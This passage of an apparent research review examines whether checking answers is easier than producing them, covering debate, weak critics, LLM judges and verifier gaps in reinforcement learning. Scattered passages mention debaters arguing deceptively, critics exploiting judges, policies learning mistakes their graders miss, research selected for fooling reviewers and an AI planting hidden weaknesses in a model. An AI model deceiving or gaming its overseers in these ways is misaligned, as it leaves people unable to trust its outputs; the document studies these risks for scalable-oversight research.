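| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
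| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Both papers mainly compare debate with consultancy, in which a solution's author defends it to the judge. Debate looks less impressive when compared with showing the judge only the solution. On mathematics, consultancy made every judge worse, mainly by persuading it to accept wrong solutions. The gpt-oss debate beat consultancy by 6 points but did no better than the solution alone, and even debate made the smallest judge worse. Debate clearly beat both alternatives in four of the eight rows.

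In the code and logic tests, debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Every critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough. Where debate helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, and most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions, so the gain seems to have come from the critic. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly "just rubber stamping" the critic's verdict. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. That gap may partly reflect problem difficulty, because critics are probably wrong more often on problems that are also hard for judges.

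One commenter objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if they are random. In reply, the researchers recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. The larger Qwen pair's gain on code was still 14.3 points, equivalent to raising $J$ by 0.29.

A judge that only repeats the critic's verdict adds little. This is harmless when the critic is honest, but in training the critic is the policy in another role and gets more reward for winning, so the judge must be able to reject the critic's verdict when it is wrong. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference, but they tested models that had not yet learned to argue deceptively.

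### Weak critics and the policy's own knowledge

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, use the weaker model as the critic. The strong model writes an answer, the weak one suggests what to reconsider, and the strong one revises. The trainer keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant. The strong model then learns to write as if it had seen the critique. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a critique $f$, training minimises

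$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where the second distribution comes from a fixed copy of the same model. The strong model is thus its own teacher, and the critique only changes what the teacher would write next.

A 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model trained with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval. The gain in scientific reasoning was much less stable. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 held-out questions but fell back to 39.3% by the last epoch.

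The weak critic accounts for only part of the improvement. The most reliable information in the process comes from the answer key or program used to filter for correct revisions. The strong model also benefits from a chance to revise. Before any training, it satisfied 77.8% of IFEval prompts in at least one of 16 attempts without critiques and 90.8% with them. Jin and colleagues then gave it the worst critiques they could find, preferring ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and it still reached 88.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the worst critiques removed the whole gain, so the content of the critiques mattered more there. The study did not test the strong model revising without a critique, which would have separated the effect of revising from the effect of the critique.

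How a policy reasons before reinforcement learning also affects what it can learn from weak rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with very little data, with noisy rewards, or with self-supervised rewards in place of correct labels. The models that failed to generalise reached their maximum training reward quickly, and their reasoning did not support their answers. Fine-tuning such models on explicit reasoning before reinforcement learning made them generalise in all three settings, but fine-tuning on the same prompts without the reasoning did not.

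## Arguments about whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope for weak graders rests on the idea that recognising a good answer takes less ability than finding one. This is almost certainly true for some mathematical puzzles, but researchers disagree about how far it applies to the essays, programs and research that people want from language models.

### A puzzle with a short certificate

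Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes 24 divisions if you try the primes in order, because the smaller answer, 89, is the 24th prime. Checking the pair 89 and 97 takes one multiplication and a quick test that both are prime. The difference grows enormously with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check the factors of their product in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

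The answer to "does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is yes, and 89 proves it. Complexity theorists call such a proof a certificate. A type of yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check, and nothing passes the check when the answer is "no". "Short" and "quick" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. The class P contains the questions that a program can answer this quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

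People often conclude more from this belief than it supports. Nobody has proved it, and a proof wouldn't show that factoring in particular is hard. The belief is also about the hardest cases as questions grow without limit, while a language model is given particular prompts of ordinary length.

Problems in NP are also guaranteed to have short certificates only for "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows whether every large grid without a solution has an equally short proof that none exists. Graders often need to establish a "no" of this kind. An input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but there may be no short proof that a program has none. And for many tasks, such as writing a good summary, nobody can write down an exact rule for checking the result.

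### Evidence from ordinary work

Jan Leike argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields outside mathematics. Leike, then at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do most AI safety research while people concentrated on evaluating it. He pointed out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, that buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and that employers judge their staff's work in a fraction of the time it took to do.

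Leike's most detailed example is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that all its reviews together take about 12. The committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% is less impressive than it sounds. Committees can also agree because they missed the same flaw. Leike claims only that the asymmetry seems to hold for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

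He also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some scrambled data contains one. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't easily test what is in them, and the market is full of poor products.

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, connects the asymmetry directly to reinforcement learning. His "verifier's law" predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. How easily developers can train a model on a task depends, in his view, on five conditions:

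1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the grader can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the solution's real quality as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the grader can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Wei's example of a task that meets all five is packing 11 equal-sized hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions and improves them by testing, worked on problems like this. A program can confirm that an arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon. It can't easily confirm that no smaller outer hexagon would work, but training doesn't require this, because a smaller arrangement earns more reward.

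As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far. But he also says that benchmarks failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so the evidence gives limited support to the claim that models solved the others because they were easy to verify.

The condition about continuous reward is also harder to meet than he suggests. Averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems, as he proposes, gives a model a graded score, but it doesn't show which of two wrong solutions to the same problem is better. If all of a policy's attempts at a problem fail, the policy still learns nothing from them under GRPO.

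The low-noise condition matters most when a policy may become more capable than its grader. Wei doesn't specify which outputs the check must be accurate on. Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves show that a reward model's scores can match quality closely on the starting policy's outputs but diverge from it later.

### How interaction helps a weak checker

A checker can verify more if it can ask questions. For example, a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she did. If he were only guessing, his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. She can therefore verify a difference that she can't see, because he can't predict her random choices.

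This is a simple interactive proof. Around 1990, complexity theorists proved that such proofs let a fast checker verify any claim in a class called PSPACE by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably much more, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

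Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, showed that a fast judge can also solve any problem in PSPACE by listening to two competing debaters. One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her to split the count, and she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, points to the second half, and Alice has to split that count as well. Five splits later, she is claiming that 91 is prime. Until then the judge has only had to check additions, and now it tests one number and finds that 91 is 7 times 13.

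In general, Alice has a winning strategy on a question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

where Alice chooses $x_0$, Bob replies with $x_1$, and so on, and $H$ is the judge's verdict. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement that keeps her on course to win. With only Alice's first statement, the formula describes NP. When the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, it describes PSPACE. The debate stays short because it follows only one line of the argument, which the debaters choose.

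The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Bob wins the prime-counting game only if he knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. He can count the primes up to 100, but counting them up to $2^{1000}$ takes roughly $2^{500}$ steps with the best method Irving and colleagues cite. They describe the result as an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

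The hope for real debates depends on their claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say needs testing for each kind of task. They also worry that during training two debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then become vulnerable when one starts lying again. A judge may also refuse to give up a belief that both debaters know is false. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, critics won by exploiting the judge, which shows how far trained debaters can be from ideal play.

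Even an honest, very capable debater may be unable to find the error in a dishonest argument, because the other debater can split a false claim into many parts so that only one is wrong and neither debater can feasibly work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. It proposes a protocol in which the first debater splits a claim into parts and the second gives probabilities for the parts instead of having to solve them. The analysis assumes that the second debater has limited computation but can consult the first debater's strategy.

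### Simpler verifiers and the value of reinforcement learning

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use the asymmetry between checking and producing to explain a puzzle about training on preference data. A developer can train a policy directly on people's choices between outputs, or first train a reward model on those choices and then use it for reinforcement learning. The second method usually works better, even though the reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that wasn't already in the data.

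Under ideal conditions, the two methods should give the same result. Suppose the policy maximises its average reward plus its entropy, which rewards variety. If $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, the best policy for a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The Bradley–Terry rule applies a function $\sigma$ to the difference between two rewards. Because $Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs, it cancels:

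$$\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_r(y_1 \mid x)-\log \pi_r(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

A reward model and its best policy fit the preference data equally well, so finding the best-fitting reward model is equivalent to finding the best-fitting policy. This equivalence requires exact optimisation and a reward model that can represent the same set of functions as the policy.

Swamy and colleagues found a large difference in practice between training directly on human preferences and adding a reward model. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with human ones. According to the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a model with 1.4 billion parameters won 49.7% of comparisons after direct training and 52.2% after a second pass through the same data. It won 59.3% when the researchers replaced the second pass with a round of training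 on its own summaries, ranked by a reward model. The reward model had learned from the same human preferences and started from the same checkpoint as the policy.

They then tried to rule out other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage hardly helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the policy easier to optimise. The reward model still produced an improvement when all the preference data came from one model's summaries, so the benefit didn't depend on training on a wide range of outputs.

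The remaining explanation is that a good reward function may be simpler than the policy that maximises it. To judge routes through a maze, for instance, a reward model needs to learn only that a route should reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every point. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning can then find the turns. A policy trained directly on the data has to learn the turns from it, and the data may not cover enough of them.

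This argument holds only if the task has a reward function that is simpler than its best policy, and if training can find simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even in a network large enough to represent both. The theory predicts that the advantage will disappear with unlimited preference data, because the data would then determine the policy everywhere.

The experiments fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better. The researchers also created two tasks where they expected no advantage. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which makes the policy much simpler, and the second stage improved its win rate by only about 1 percentage point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's wording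 follows a reference summary, and the second stage brought no improvement. Scoring by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summaries, and a model that knew them could repeat them.

These two tests can't completely isolate the cause. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind, and a reward model that can't learn the reference summaries would be a poor grader under almost any theory. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

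Their advantage also differs from the one in the factoring puzzle because it concerns how many examples a model needs to learn a task. The reward model used for one round of training also doesn't have to withstand a long search for its errors. Raychev and colleagues, by contrast, trained their policies against judges for hundreds of steps, and policies trained against larger judges usually wrote better stories.

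### Wentworth's objection and the replies

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that examples from NP can't support a general rule because a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, since it can print one word and end, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

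A commenter suggested an example that reverses the factoring puzzle. It is easy to produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to check. Another commenter's answer to the halting example, that the checker should demand a proof, also works here. If the producer supplies 89 and 97 along with 8,633, the checker can again verify the answer with one multiplication.

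Another reply was that a checker can reject anything it can't easily verify. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is barely taller can avoid a difficult measurement by asking for a taller pile. Likewise, they can send back a program if they can't tell whether it will stop. In reinforcement learning, rejecting hard-to-check outputs would make the correct ones false negatives. Egashira and colleagues found that such errors mostly delayed learning. The model being trained might also learn to write solutions that are easier to check. However, the developer would lose any good solutions that have no easily checked form.

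To defend the claim that checking is easier than producing, one commenter argued formally that it never has to be harder. If an algorithm can produce solutions to a problem, a checker can always run it instead of reading a proof. This assumes that the checker can run the algorithm, but a grader weaker than the policy may not be able to, which is why such a grader depends on checking being easier.

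The most useful reply for a weak grader is that a flaw is usually much easier to confirm, once someone has identified it, than to find. Finding a security hole in a program, for example, may take an expert many hours. Leike makes the same point in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he suggests having one model point out possible bugs in another model's code. The commenter who made this reply had also looked at programs from a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

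Wentworth was not persuaded, arguing that people would usually miss a flaw that is hard to confirm even once it is pointed out, so not having seen such flaws is weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter answered that researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and can use areas where the truth eventually comes out, such as security, where an attacker can demonstrate a vulnerability by exploiting it.

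This would be valuable evidence, but another participant pointed out that confirming each reported bug doesn't establish that no bugs remain. A critic that reports every flaw it finds can make a program much safer, but a grader that approves the program must also treat the absence of further reports as evidence that there are no more bugs.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that this disagreement accounts for most of the difference between his expectations about AI and Paul Christiano's. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate work to AI systems and catch their failures. But checking can be easier than producing and still be hard. A proof might take a mathematician a year to find and only a month to check, but a grader that loses track after one page still can't check it.

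### Typical and selected candidates

The two sides often have different kinds of outputs in mind. Reviewers may judge typical submissions well but do badly on a paper chosen from thousands because it impressed them. Reinforcement learning selects outputs this way at every step, since it reinforces the ones that pass.

Even when nobody is trying to mislead a grader, most of the outputs it selects can be wrong if correct outputs are rare. For example, if a policy succeeds at a difficult task once in 1,000 attempts, and the grader accepts every correct output and 1% of wrong ones, the grader gives the right verdict on 99% of all outputs. But out of 1,000 attempts, it will accept the correct one and about ten wrong ones, so roughly ten out of eleven accepted outputs will be wrong.

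The policy could still learn from this grader if the errors were random. But if they all favoured one kind of wrong output, training could make that kind common, and the 99% measured on typical outputs would no longer predict how well the grader performs.

NP doesn't have this problem, because its definition rules out false certificates. Multiplying two proposed factors of 8,633 will always expose a wrong pair, however long someone searched for it. Leike's examples from sport, shopping and peer review lack this guarantee. They show that people can often judge work that nobody has optimised against their judgement. He acknowledges this limit, noting that adversarial inputs may be much harder to evaluate and that even superhuman Go programs lose to simple exploits. He also imagines an AI system planting a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training. An evaluator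 who didn't know about the method would miss the weakness.

A commenter on Leike's earlier proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, considered the main problem with having AI do safety research to be that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. The concern is realistic, since Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained, while its correctness barely changed.

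Wentworth's halting example has the opposite weakness. It compares the effort of producing one convenient program with the effort of checking any program. Most programs that a beginner writes to print a word and stop would be easy to check by running them for a second. The hard cases matter for a grader only if the policy can earn reward by producing them. A grader that rejects whatever it can't confirm, as a proof assistant does, gives no reward for them. A judge that decides by general impression is more vulnerable, because it may accept a persuasive solution that it can't follow.

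### When checking means redoing the work or waiting

For some tasks, checking a solution takes about as much work as producing it. Wei's examples include adding two 900-digit numbers and writing certain data-processing programs, which take as long to follow as to write. Leike adds the example of code that may be too dangerous to run, where a reviewer who can't test the program may find it easier to write a new one than to search for a hidden flaw. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

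On such tasks, the asymmetry doesn't help a grader that is less able than the policy. Wei points out that developers can create an asymmetry by doing some of the work in advance. With an answer key, they can check a sum at a glance, and a good set of tests can replace a slow reading of a program. One reference answer also works for every output to the same prompt, including all 64 in each of *DeepSeekMath*'s groups, so the initial work can soon save more time than it took.

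Preparation helps much less when the result takes a long time to appear. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, as Wei notes, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years. Reinforcement learning needs a reward before each update. If each trial took a year, a run of 200 steps would take 200 years, even if all the trials within a step ran at the same time, because each step's proposals come from a policy trained on the previous step's results. A developer would therefore have to reward diets that a judge predicts will work, without knowing for years which predictions were wrong.

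## Measuring whether models verify better than they generate

Researchers can measure how well a particular model checks answers, which they can't determine from general arguments. The results depend on the task, on which model wrote the answers, and on what counts as verifying "better" than generating.

### The gain from filtering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that comes from filtering or reweighting a model's outputs by a verifier's scores:

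$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = Q(f_g) - Q(f)$$

Here $f$ is the generator, $g$ is the verifier, $Q$ is average quality, and $f_g$ stands for the generator's outputs after filtering. When a model checks its own work, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are correct. As a verifier, it accepts 30 of the correct answers and 15 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 45 accepted answers, 67% are correct, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 27 points. The relative gap divides this by 60 points, the most that accuracy could have risen, which gives 0.44.

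For a single question with accept-or-reject verdicts, the gap follows from $J$, the difference between the true and false positive rates. If $p$ is the share of correct outputs and $a$ is the share that the verifier accepts,

$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{J\,p(1-p)}{a}$$

The gap is positive whenever $J$ is positive, even if the model's verdicts are right less often than its answers. For example, a model that answers correctly 90% of the time might accept 80% of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. Only 77% of its verdicts are right, but filtering still raises its accuracy by 3.5 points. The gap also has to be small for a model that rarely makes mistakes, since even a perfect verifier could add only one point at 99% accuracy.

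### What the gap looked like in 2024

Song and colleagues tested base models (models without training to follow instructions) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all now several generations old. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. When models reasoned before scoring an answer, the relative gap on mathematics grew steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. Another method scored answers by the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct". With some versions of this method, even models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters gained nothing.

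Nearly all the methods failed to improve the smallest models, although these models could solve some of the problems. The exceptions depended on careful tuning. For example, a Qwen-2 model with 0.5 billion parameters gained 3.4 points from one method with a well-chosen threshold.

Models can gain little from checking their answers even when checking is easy in theory. Confirming a completed four-by-four Sudoku grid takes only a few comparisons, yet Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained no accuracy from checking their grids. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers using its own checks raised that by 17 points. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the same model answered 41% correctly but gained less than one point from filtering. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its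 answer against.

When one model checked another's work, the gap widened as the verifier's capacity increased and narrowed as the generator's increased. Using a smaller model to check a larger one did not always help.

The researchers also trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had accepted, then repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Single attempts became more accurate, but the models solved fewer questions than before when given many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that, on some questions, the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. For the two smaller models, some of the first round's improvement came only from learning the required answer format.

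### Difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength

Several factors affect the gap between how well a model verifies and how well it generates. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out to separate them in *Variation in Verification*. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o check one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The verifiers had no answer key.

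Problem difficulty mainly affected how many correct solutions the verifiers accepted. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they often rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong. Errors in the verifier's own solution appeared in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions the verifiers caught.

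The strength of the generator mattered much more for catching errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker generators often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones were more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, which made their wrong solutions look sound.

A verifier's problem-solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where its accuracy rose steadily with that ability. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On easy problems, small improvements in solving ability brought large gains in checking, but only once the verifier could solve about 90% of them.

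How hard a problem is to solve does not fully determine how hard its solutions are to check. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) trained a model specifically to verify competition mathematics. The verifier still failed 17 times out of 64 on a problem that the solver got right in 67% of attempts.

These effects explain why a fixed verifier helps weak or medium generators most. The following hypothetical figures show how they combine:

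| Generator | Correct before filtering | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct after filtering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 80% | 75% | 26% | 16 points |
| Medium | 50% | 90% | 65% | 72% | 22 points |
| Strong | 85% | 97% | 20% | 87% | 2 points |

The weak generator produces so few correct outputs that most of the outputs the verifier accepts are still wrong. The strong generator has less room to improve, and its errors are harder to catch. If the verifier rejected 58% of those errors, which would give the same $J$ as in the other two rows, the gain would be 8 points instead of 2.

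Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o as the verifier. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B trailed Gemma-2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points afterwards. On the full problem sets, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between weaker and stronger generators. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter verifier also narrowed when the generator was strong, because both verifiers missed more of its errors. A larger verifier may therefore help least with strong policies, even though they need one most.

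The drop from 68% to 17% would matter in training too, because $J$ would fall from 0.68 to 0.17 even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution. If the errors were random, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that learning would take about four times as long. Errors that look like sound reasoning are probably not random, so the policy might also learn to make more of them.

### Facts that models recognise before they can recall them

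In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) instead compare how often a model answers a factual question correctly with how well it accepts true answers and rejects false ones when someone else proposes them. To control what the models had seen, they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease.

The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall fell sharply, while recognition declined more slowly. When the researchers changed the answer to a question and trained on the new version, the models stopped giving the old answer but often accepted both answers as correct. A judge that still accepts old answers could reward a policy for giving them.

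Larger commercial models showed similar gaps on real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about half the time. When given a score to check, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. More reasoning did not close the gap, but it closed for facts with more coverage, because the model could also recall those.

These results seem to conflict with the near-zero gap on Natural Questions. One likely reason is that Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers themselves, while Song's models checked their own mistakes. A model that gives a wrong date because it associates that date with the event will probably accept the date when it checks the answer. If a judge has similar associations to the policy, the near-zero gap is more relevant to training.

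### Cases where recognition falls behind

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compares models with people. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 outperformed people at producing answers but did worse than they did at picking the right answer from a list. A model can be worse than people at picking answers and still be better at picking than at generating, as models were in the image experiments.

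GPT-4 did worst on tests with subtle errors. When it had to pick the right summary of an article, it was correct 100% of the time if the alternatives were plainly off topic, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 19% is a poor guide to current judges. But the drop shows how much a measured gap can depend on the wrong answers researchers choose. A policy in training can produce harder wrong answers as it learns which mistakes its judge misses.

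### Judges trained on older models' outputs

Developers often train a judge on outputs from existing models and then use it on newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how this affects the judge's accuracy. They divided generators into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three judges, each with three methods, to choose the correct solution from pairs containing one right and one wrong solution by the same generator.

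All nine judges trained on the weaker group's solutions were less accurate on the stronger group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The judges were less familiar with these solutions, but the stronger group's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. A second comparison tested judges on the same solutions, all from the stronger group. Judges trained on that group's solutions were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than judges trained on the weaker group's, so unfamiliarity accounted for part of the drop.

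Training on newer solutions did little harm to accuracy on older ones. On the weaker group's solutions, judges trained on newer solutions scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those older solutions. New questions lowered accuracy more. Nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points, even though the solutions came from the same generators.

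These losses are modest, and the judges were still of some use when stronger models appeared. However, none of the generators had trained against the judges, so none had learned to produce solutions that the judges got wrong.

### Mistakes that the judge and policy share

A judge may be accurate on average but miss the mistakes that matter because it makes them too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models' answers are with an index called CAPA. Raw agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. CAPA corrects for this:

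$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models give to each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. If the two models agree 90.5% of the time when 81% is expected by chance, the index is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

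Shared mistakes can remove the gap. Suppose a policy and a judge each solve 80% of the questions, and the judge checks an answer by comparing it with its own. If their mistakes are unrelated and each question has many possible wrong answers, the judge will reject almost every wrong answer. It will also reject correct answers to the questions it gets wrong, so $J$ is about 0.8. If the two models make identical mistakes, the judge still solves 80% of the questions but accepts every answer, so $J$ is zero.

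Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Davidson and colleagues observed something similar in two commercial models from 2026, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each got more than 90% of questions about share prices right, but their mistakes coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict. Using a judge from another company may therefore give less protection than it appears to.

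Differences between models can also help in training. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a strong model trained on a weak model's labels improved more on tasks where the two were less alike. The weak model could contribute knowledge that the strong one lacked.

### Why an equal judge saves few labels

A developer might use human labels to correct for a judge's mistakes. The judge scores many outputs, experts label a small random sample of them, and the difference between the judge's scores and the experts' labels on that sample is used to estimate the judge's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ask in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* how many expert labels this method can save when measuring a model's average score.

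If the judge's verdicts cost nothing and the developer can collect any number of them, the number of labels required for a given precision falls from $n$ to

$$n(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate at its task than the evaluated model. The judge can then save at most half the labels. The theorem also requires that true scores and verdicts be either 0 or 1, that the labelled outputs be independent random draws from the same population, and that the correction method give an unbiased estimate. A slightly weaker result covers judges that give graded scores.

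For example, suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the judge also gives 100 wrong verdicts. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong outputs along with 100 correct ones. The developer then needs 556 labels to get the precision that 1,000 would give without the judge. If the judge wrongly accepts 50 outputs and wrongly rejects 50, the developer needs about 800. If it accepts all 1,000 outputs, its verdicts carry no information, and the developer still needs 1,000 labels.

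In experiments on two benchmarks, savings rarely exceeded half, and did so only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. A judge could do better on a strong model if its verdicts were right more often than the model's answers. For a model that is 90% accurate, the judge's verdicts would have to be more than 90% accurate, which is a much higher standard than a positive gap under Song's definition.

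Without such a correction, a judge can even rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing answers with its own, which are right 80% of the time. Models A and B both get all of those questions right, plus some that the judge gets wrong, for overall accuracies of 85% and 95%. Model A agrees with the judge on 95% of the questions because it shares most of the judge's mistakes, while model B agrees on only 85%. If a policy improved from A's level to B's, its reward would fall, and further training would push it back towards the judge's mistakes. Real judges are rarely this extreme. When Llama-3-70B judged ten leading models, it got their order badly wrong but did not fully reverse it.

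### Why a static gap does not predict training

Filtering measures how much a verifier can improve one set of outputs, but training changes the outputs repeatedly, so even a small gap can support a large improvement if the verifier's errors are random. In the earlier example, one round of filtering raised a model's accuracy from 90% to only 93.5%. Each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong outputs by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 1.6 here. If the model learned to reproduce the filtered outputs and the two rates stayed the same, its accuracy would reach 99% after five rounds.

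Song and colleagues' models stopped improving much sooner, which suggests that their errors were not random. The wrong answers that survived one round were the ones the model tended to accept, so checking again removed few of them. A knockout tournament between answers showed a similar effect without any training. Each round generally improved the results less than the one before, because more of the remaining wrong answers were ones the verifier had mistakenly preferred.

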